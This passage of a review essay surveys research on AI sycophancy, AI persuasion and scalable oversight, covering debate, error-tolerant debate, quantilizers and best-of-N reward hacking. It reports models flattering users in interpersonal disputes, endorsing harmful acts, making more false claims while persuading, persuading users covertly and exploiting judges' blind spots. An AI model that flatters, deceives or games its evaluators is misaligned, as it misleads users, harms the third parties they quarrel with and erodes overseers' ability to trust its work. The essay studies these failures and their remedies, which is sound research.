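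Not all of that 48 per cent is flattery. A model that answered by tossing a coin would clear both narrators in 25 per cent of pairs, and one that cleared 70 per cent of people at random would do so in 49 per cent. Another test suggests that this kind of leniency matters. When the team rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user no longer seemed to be a party to the dispute, GPT-4o offered emotional validation to both sides in 29 per cent of pairs, down from 69 per cent. But it still cleared both sides in 35 per cent of pairs, down from 40, and two Llama models did so about as often as before. Emotional validation therefore depends heavily on who is asking, while the verdict seems to depend more on whose version of events the model has read. A person who heard only one side might make the same mistake. Whether the cause is flattery or a one-sided account, both parties to a quarrel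 can consult the same model and come away believing they did nothing wrong.

Newer results are mixed. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models still cleared both narrators in 62.9 per cent of pairs. Published rates may also differ from what ordinary users see. Researchers usually test models through programming interfaces, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that chat apps behave differently.

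### What approval does to the person who receives it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how flattering advice affects people. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer at fault, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For each set, they counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

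According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, a figure that news reports have interpreted in different ways. It is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time and models 87 per cent on average, a difference of 48 points. A 48 per cent increase on the human rate would give only 58 per cent. On the Reddit posts, models endorsed the writer in 51 per cent of cases and people in none, so no percentage increase can be calculated. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reported that models were twice as likely as people to endorse the Reddit writers. That ratio roughly fits the advice questions, but the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers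 had chosen posts that readers condemned.

These rates leave out answers that took no clear side, and on the advice questions the median model took a clear side only 885 times out of 3,027. The size of the gap also depends on the models and on how researchers grade the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four smaller models and a different AI grader, and found a gap of 17.8 points on the same kind of questions.

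Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had faulted the writer but GPT-4o had not. They weren't told what the readers had decided. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions, about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove of them.

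Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
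| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages people wrote showed the same pattern. 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to ask it for advice again.

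Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgments. Participants trusted a supposed human adviser more than an AI, but flattery influenced them about as much either way.

In the imagined disputes, flattery moved people away from the verdict of Reddit readers who had no stake in the matter. That is reasonable evidence of a moral error, although those readers have blind spots of their own. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the critical AI in these disputes was instructed to criticize the user politely. The live experiment is harder to interpret, because no independent judge had decided who was at fault and the comparison chatbot criticized users whatever they had done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint that they deliberately asked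 for ambiguous conflicts, in which people's views might change. Some participants may therefore have learned to excuse themselves, and others to blame themselves unfairly.

Random assignment still means that the two groups in the live experiment should have brought similar conflicts, so if one group judged itself a full point more in the right than the other, at least one of them was wrong on average. But the experiment can't show which, because nobody judged their conflict without advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

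### The person who is missing from the conversation

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, only the user reads the answer and can rate it. If the answer wrongly persuades the user not to apologize, the sister bears much of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comforting answer is worth 1 point to the user and −3 to the sister, while a frank answer is worth −1 to the user and 3 to the sister. The frank answer is better overall, with a total of 2 rather than −2, but training on the user's ratings counts only the user's points and so favors the comforting answer. The sister's interests are like the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which an optimizer sacrifices because its score leaves them out.

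The user may also pay later, by losing the relationship, but usually gives the rating before that happens.

Unlike a chatbot, a friend has reasons to avoid flattery. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend who gives advice on a quarrel may think about everyone it affects and the consequences in their shared community. A chatbot will never meet the other person in the quarrel or have to explain its advice to them. In the *Science* experiments, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so users were missing the information most likely to change their minds.

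If the missing person is part of the cause, including that person in training should reduce the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with simulated people. For each user request, a model lists the people the advice could affect and keeps the most relevant ones. For a researcher who wants AI to write their conference reviews, for example, it selected the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner. The model then simulates the user and each of these people to predict whether they would veto each of several possible answers. Training favours answers that nobody vetoes over answers that at least one person vetoes.

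After this training, the share of pairs in which models cleared both narrators fell from 62.9 to 26.6 per cent. The share of cases in which they sided with Reddit writers whom readers had faulted fell from 75.0 to 34.1 per cent. The results fit the idea that training which considers only the user contributes to sycophancy, but they are not conclusive, because any training that makes a model more critical would lower both figures. The rule also gives everyone involved a veto, including someone who has behaved badly. If a user asks whether to leave a cruel partner, the partner might veto the right answer.

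### Advice that moved people away from their first leanings

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that flattering advice can make people's choices less extreme. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. The decisions included dividing savings between a safe account and the stock market, estimating a tax bill, and sharing money with a stranger.

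For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the conversation opened with a message stating the participant's leaning.

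The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported that leaning than one that did not. If participants had taken these considerations at face value, the two groups should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent predicted that this would happen.

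The ordinary chatbot instead brought the groups closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned towards the higher option chose amounts 1.03 standard deviations above those chosen by people who leaned the other way. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. People who talked to this chatbot also made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer. The chatbot with the added instruction raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time and had almost no effect on the gap. So the extra flattery removed the benefit of the advice, but it did not make choices more extreme than having no advice.

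The result is weaker for the eight tasks that involved a moral or social trade-off, such as whether to contribute to a shared fund or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. In these tasks the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations (standard error 0.07), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. The reduction in the other tasks was 0.16 standard deviations, but the difference between the two kinds of task was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that AI advice made moral choices more extreme, but it doesn't show that the advice moderated them.

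Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and slightly less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent participants' opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the side the user leaned towards on average, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

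This result can be consistent with the finding in *Science* that people prefer flattery, because the two studies offered different choices. The *Science* study compared approval with disapproval, while this one compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Both results make sense if people want agreement only up to a point. Companies would then have little reason to make their models more flattering, but would lose users' goodwill by making them much more critical.

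### Why the two studies disagree

The live experiment in *Science* and the economists' experiment differ in nearly every important respect.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the chat | A real conflict in the user's past | A new decision in a game or survey |
| What the flattering AI was compared with | An AI that disapproved of the user | No AI |
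| Outcome | Belief in being right and willingness to repair | The decision itself, often with real money at stake |

The choice of comparison could explain much of the conflict. In the live experiment, participants' average belief that they were right was about 4.2 after the critical chatbot and 5.2 after the flattering one. Criticism caused the whole difference if people who received no advice would also have averaged 5.2, and flattery caused it if they would have averaged 4.2. Research on political opinions fits the first possibility better. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarizing issues, while models deliberately made sycophantic or critical sometimes did.

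The studies also measured different outcomes. In the economists' experiment, people advised by the more sycophantic chatbot made about the same choices as they would have without advice, but they became slightly more confident in their first leaning, by about 0.06 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot did not raise this confidence. Confidence in a first leaning is closer than choice to what the *Science* study measured, which was people's conviction that they were right.

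Another difference is the information the chatbot has. A participant deciding how much to put into a shared fund learned from the chatbot that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the contributor. Even a biased adviser can be useful if it supplies facts like that, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. But in a family quarrel, the chatbot has only one party's account of what happened. It can still raise the other person's likely point of view, though flattering replies seldom do.

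Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they were at fault. The model clears 90 per cent of people who were not at fault and 51 per cent of those who were, the second figure being the rate for Reddit writers in the *Science* study. If the model clears the user, the chance that they were at fault is

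0.51 / (0.51 + 0.90) = 36 per cent.

If the model faults a user, the chance that they were at fault is 83 per cent. A user who knows these rates will be too easy on themselves in some cases and too hard in others, but won't be misled on average. A user who wrongly believes that the model is right nine times in ten will, after being cleared, put the chance that they were at fault at only 10 per cent. Across all cases, such users will think they were at fault 34 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

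Whether flattery misleads people therefore depends partly on how well they discount it. In the economists' experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, which suggests experience helps. But participants in the *Science* study often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment flattery had a larger effect on those who thought their adviser objective. People may be better at discounting praise for an investment plan than praise for how they treated a friend, because they have more reason to want the praise about the friend to be true.

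Telling people about the flattery does not seem to be enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested labels warning people that a model was sycophantic. The labels changed what people thought of the model but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A judgment that survives such a warning is not necessarily more trustworthy, because a general warning doesn't tell people which sentences are flattery or what the other person in the quarrel would say. Similarly, telling the judges of OpenAI's robot hand that camera angles can mislead would not give them the information a second angle would.

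Nobody has yet combined the two designs. A combined study would randomly assign people with a real conflict to an ordinary chatbot, a critical one or no chatbot, then have an independent judge hear both sides and decide who was at fault.

### Ratings before and after people act

Both studies measured people's reactions within minutes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week experiment with 12 sessions, and reports that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. If so, flattery could harm relationships even when it does not change how anyone judges a particular quarrel.

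In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships. In some, Claude passed firm moral judgment on a partner or relative based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

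Users gave these potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up ratings than ordinary ones. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward potentially harmful behavior, as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-4o. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the researchers could not follow people after the chat. But some users returned to a conversation after acting on the advice, and a few said they regretted it. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that Claude had written. But they stayed high among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

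## Can reflection, debate or AI assistance correct the judge?

Many of the errors described so far came from quick judgments, such as a thumbs-up or an angry reply. In 2018, Rohin Shah questioned Wei Dai's comparison between human values and machine learning. Shah expected snap judgments of value to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but was not convinced that explicit reasoning would. A person who stops to think can notice that a case is unlike anything they have met before. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to the ones it learned from.

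Dai replied that some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong, and that these may be the adversarial examples of explicit reasoning. Reasoning might eventually lead people to the right answers, given enough time and friendly discussion, but Dai thought it could often be wrong before then and might succeed only for the few people who are especially good at it.

Dai granted that the confusion people feel when intuition and reasoning disagree is a safeguard. But the two can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe, or a person can be so confident in one that they override the other. Even when the safeguard works, it is unclear what a confused person should do next. Dai thought the safeguard often protects people from manipulation by other people, with cults and Nazism among the exceptions, but that it would probably fail under heavier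 optimization. Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. Shah added that combining several neural networks does little to stop adversarial pictures, because a picture that fools one network tends to fool the others.

Paul Christiano did not dispute the weak form of Dai's claim, and he thought that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He expected the remedies for people to differ from those for classifiers, which engineers can retrain on the pictures that fooled them. He had in mind technologies and policies that would help people deliberate or protect them from pressures that distort their thinking. He also suggested that an AI could answer to people in a safe environment, or to idealized versions of them, instead of to people as they are. Dai doubted that even idealized people would be perfectly safe.

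### What persuades people in an open argument

If careful thought protects people from bad arguments, false claims should persuade them less than true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models tried to persuade participants of a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

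Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 points on average with this instruction, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms worked less well than the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

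Most of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when they made more claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

The researchers also used best-of-N to find persuasive replies. At each turn, the model generated at least 12 candidates, and a reward model selected the one it predicted would most change the person's mind. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations. This selection raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Across the open models tested, it also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the reward model's score did not reward falsehood. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information,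 it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Debaters who received coaching matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

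Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

This doesn't prove that the participants reasoned badly. Someone who weighs evidence sensibly can still go wrong with about 14 minutes and no easy way to check 37 claims. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be a clearer flaw. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

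The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants may have corrected some mistakes over time, but forgetting a good argument would produce the same decline.

In the experiment that came closest to a moral choice, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiment did not test whether the extra giving was a mistake, which depends on one's views about charity.

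### Open argument compared with covert argument

People might resist persuasion better when they can see it coming. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert and open persuasion on 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

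The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. Four in ten never saw it mention basic income, and when it did, it typically wrote 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. These users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but more of them would also notice the attempt to influence them.

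Yet people in the open conversation changed their minds even though they noticed the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them than other participants rated a chatbot that chatted about autumn. It moved supporters of basic income against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Because the chatbot could persuade people in either direction, their agreement is poor evidence of which side is right.

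These results suggest that people may not reject a bad argument even when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. But open argument can correct mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Hearing the other side may also have improved some participants' views on basic income.

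None of these experiments tested Dai's prediction about heavier optimization. The strongest method chose among 20 replies at a time, which is mild optimization compared with training a model directly to change people's minds. The experiments also measured political opinions without establishing which ones were mistaken.

### How debate is supposed to help

A judge who hears only one side of an argument may never learn what is wrong with it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Debate is the best-known form of scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, usually by reducing a hard question to easier ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes "moral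 blind spots" among the human weaknesses that could introduce systematic errors into training.

Suppose a claim depends on 1,024 statements, all of which have to be true, and the judge has time to check only one. The claim's defender splits the statements in half, and the opponent chooses the half it thinks contains an error. After ten rounds, one statement remains, and the judge checks it. If the original claim is false, a capable opponent can always lead the judge to a false statement.

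Debate can also lead the judge to a blind spot. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true statements, at random. If a true claim depends on 1,024 true statements, there is a 99.997 per cent chance that the judge will reject at least one of them. A dishonest opponent who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer the debate to that statement and win. Debate therefore works only if true arguments have an advantage when both sides know how to exploit the judge.

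According to AISI, earlier experiments at OpenAI with human participants found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. To address the ambiguity, researchers proposed cross-examination, in which one side questions a saved copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate. Human debaters cannot fully imitate this. Theoretical work supports a newer version, prover-estimator debate, as a remedy for the hidden flaws, but AISI's agenda lists testing it with people as future work.

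### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate tolerate a limited number of human errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions R, as long as

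Pr(x is in R) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn at random from a distribution μ. Whenever the debate puts a question from R to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

This protects against false claims, although it sounds unfair to Alice. If the judge's errors would let Alice win with a false claim, Bob can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. He then wins, as he would with a perfect judge.

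The drawback is that some true claims also lose, because a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers. If Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. A claim that depends on 1,024 statements all being true fails if Bob can overwrite even one of them. A claim with several independent lines of support has a better chance.

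Bob's set would usually be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Developers can sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject more than his allowance. Irving acknowledges that Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

A more serious difficulty is choosing the distribution μ. If μ represents the questions people normally face, the judge may be right about nearly all of them but wrong about many of the questions that come up in debates. Suppose the judge errs on one ordinary question in 1,000. If trained debaters learn to draw half their questions from those the judge gets wrong, the judge will be wrong on at least half of the debaters' questions, even though its error rate on ordinary questions is unchanged. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters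 ask and could define μ as those questions instead, but they would still have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about them.

Dai raised two objections in the discussion that followed. One was that Bob's allowance might be large enough to defeat almost any claim. The questions relevant to a single topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so if Bob can choose his set after hearing the topic, he may be able to overwrite every relevant answer.

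Dai also asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers, which would give developers some idea of ε. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the work they needed, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

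Setting ε this way would give developers as much protection as their resources allowed, but would not ensure that it was enough. Comparison with a better-resourced team should work well for factual mistakes. It is less promising for moral mistakes, because a larger team may share the judge's blind spot, and even philosophers who claimed expertise were affected by the order in which they read moral cases.

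### Checking an AI that is usually right

AI assistance can also help a judge without a formal debate. In a 2022 study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations to find out why. On a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they did not consult the model, and each additional message they sent was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer.

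Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows 40 per cent of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest. They will score 55 per cent on average. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, including on the questions the person can't answer, a person who defers to it on those questions will score 82 per cent. Together they score higher than either would alone, even though the person never detects a mistake by the model. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

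On another test, which asked about long stories that people did not have time to read, the length of the conversation made no significant difference, so deferring in this way can't explain all of the original result.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who could talk to it freely were right 69 per cent. Others also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very simple form of debate, and scored 73 per cent. That was not significantly different from the model alone, so the arguments gave people no clear advantage over simply accepting its answers.

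In the main experiment, people had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

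The suggestions did not help. People who received them got 73 per cent of the questions right, while people without them got 74 per cent. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75 per cent. Experts judged that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. One participant became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

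That participant's reasoning is reasonable in itself. Suppose an adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, and research exposes 30 per cent of its errors without casting doubt on any correct answer. Someone who finds no problem should then raise their confidence in the answer from 75 to 81 per cent, while someone who finds an error should drop theirs to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 57 per cent, but in the experiment it rose. This fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation that people gave too much weight to evidence supporting the answer they had already seen. People may also have overestimated how likely their research was to uncover a mistake.

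Recchia and colleagues warn that their results apply to simple methods and non-expert judges, and may not hold for full debates. Their questions also had answers that experts could verify. A judge checking an AI's moral advice would also be tempted to trust a usually reliable adviser, but would find it harder to recognize a contradiction. As a precaution, judges could commit to a view before they learn which answer the AI recommends. This would be difficult with a well-known model, because judges may already guess what it would say.

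### The errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval also changes which errors reviewers face. They focus on AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe, and their argument does not assume that these agents sabotage anything. It applies to tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors, which is often true of moral questions.

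If reviewers penalize the errors they notice, training will reduce those errors and leave the rest. Suppose an untrained model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the others, 19 errors remain. The model is much more accurate, but reviewers still miss 10 errors, and the share they catch has fallen from 90 per cent to 47 per cent (9 of 19).

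In this example, the reviewers' failure rate rises as the model improves only because the easy errors are gone. The greater danger is that people who see fewer errors will give the model more important work, where missed errors do more harm. Training could also increase the number of missed errors if it rewards answers for looking right, as it did when Wen and colleagues' reward model lacked the information it needed.

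Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 11 people each have a 70 per cent chance of spotting a flaw. If their errors are independent, a majority will spot it 92 per cent of the time. But a majority will miss it, however many people take part, if they all share the blind spot that hides it. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about evidence. Ten studies that seem to show an AI is safe can all be wrong if they depend on the same mistaken assumption.

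They also doubt that debate or other ways of dividing up a question can remove the need for difficult judgments. Someone still has to decide, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are for the hardest questions.

Their argument is about what could happen, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. They suggest testing possible remedies on tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. Researchers could then measure whether a remedy helps non-experts reach the experts' answers.

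Moral questions have no equally trusted experts, but researchers could start with cases where people's own judgments conflict. One is the story of the company that sold the rights to its cancer drug, which readers judged more harshly once they could compare it with the version where the company raised the price itself. In a debate, the side criticizing the sale could raise this comparison and the other side could try to rebut it. If judges who first saw only one version usually came to agree with those who had seen both, debate would have corrected a moral blind spot.

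## Can optimization be limited or redirected and still be useful?

If nobody can make the judge reliable enough, developers can still change how they use its verdicts. They can optimize less strongly for high scores, as Stuart Armstrong suggested in 2014, or optimize for something better than quick approval.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an exact rule for limited search. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the available options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. The options come from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer. A plan that lowers cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness might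 score well, but people would almost never choose it, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it either.

If an option has probability p in the base distribution, a quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q. Whatever the harm is, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system picked at random from the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent. Taylor proved that no other rule that guarantees this limit achieves a higher expected score.

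The blind-spot judge from the earlier worked example scores ordinary proposals exactly right, but it wrongly gives a 10 to one proposal in every 10,000, whose true value is −3. A quantilizer using this judge would get the following results.

| Fraction to pick from | Share of picks in the blind spot | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.74 | 2.61 |
| Top 0.2% | 5% | 3.53 | 2.88 |
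| Top 0.1% | 10% | 4.06 | 2.76 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 10.00 | −3.00 |

The best of these results, 2.88, is slightly higher than best-of-N's peak of 2.74. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it makes any option at most N times as likely. Best-of-100 and a pick from the top 1 per cent therefore have the same limit on harm, but the quantilizer's picks are worth 2.61 on average, compared with 2.45 for best-of-100. Drawing more candidates also doesn't make a quantilizer riskier, because the top 1 per cent of a million proposals is no more extreme than the top 1 per cent of a thousand.

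*Another view of quantilizers* explains the rule as a cautious way to use a score that is accurate on average but may be badly wrong somewhere. Suppose the judge overrates proposals by ε on average across the base distribution. In the worst case, all of that error falls on the options the quantilizer picks from, so

average true value ≥ average score − ε/q.

The blind-spot judge is exactly this worst case. Its average error is 0.0013 overall, but 0.13 within the top 1 per cent and 13 within the top 0.01 per cent. The top 1 per cent is therefore worth 2.74 − 0.13 = 2.61, and the top 0.01 per cent is worth 10 − 13 = −3.

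Developers would need to know ε to choose q well, but here all of ε comes from one proposal in 10,000, which an audit could easily miss. Unnecessary caution also sacrifices value. If the blind spot covered only one proposal in a million, picking from the top 0.01 per cent would give an average true value of 3.89, compared with 2.66 for the top 1 per cent. A company that chose the safer setting could lose customers to a rival that optimized harder and had not yet had problems.

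The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many choices. If a quantilizer makes two decisions, each from the top eighth of options, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely rather than 8. A chatbot that picked each of 20 replies from the better half of what a person might write could make some conversations about a million times as likely (2^20). Each reply would look ordinary, but together they could lead a user to a conclusion that hardly any human adviser would have argued for. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness, along with cases where even ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

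For moral judgment, the most serious limit is that the guarantee compares harm with what is already normal. *when to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that people may leave some failures out of a score, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Common moral blind spots break this assumption, so a quantilizer protects against rare failures but not against a prejudice that shapes everyday behaviour. Suppose 2 per cent of ordinary replies to people in a quarrel flatter them unfairly, and the judge likes those replies best. The top 1 per cent of replies would then all be unfair flattery.

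### Stopping best-of-N in time

Most developers who use best-of-N would rather keep it and find out when to stop adding candidates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It takes a sample of answers for which developers know both the proxy score and the true quality, converts the scores to ranks, and calculates the N at which drawing more candidates stops helping. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes a lower one. In a simulation with 60,000 answers, the researchers made the score misleading only for the top 5 per cent. From about N = 50, the tuned soft version gave answers around 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-N.

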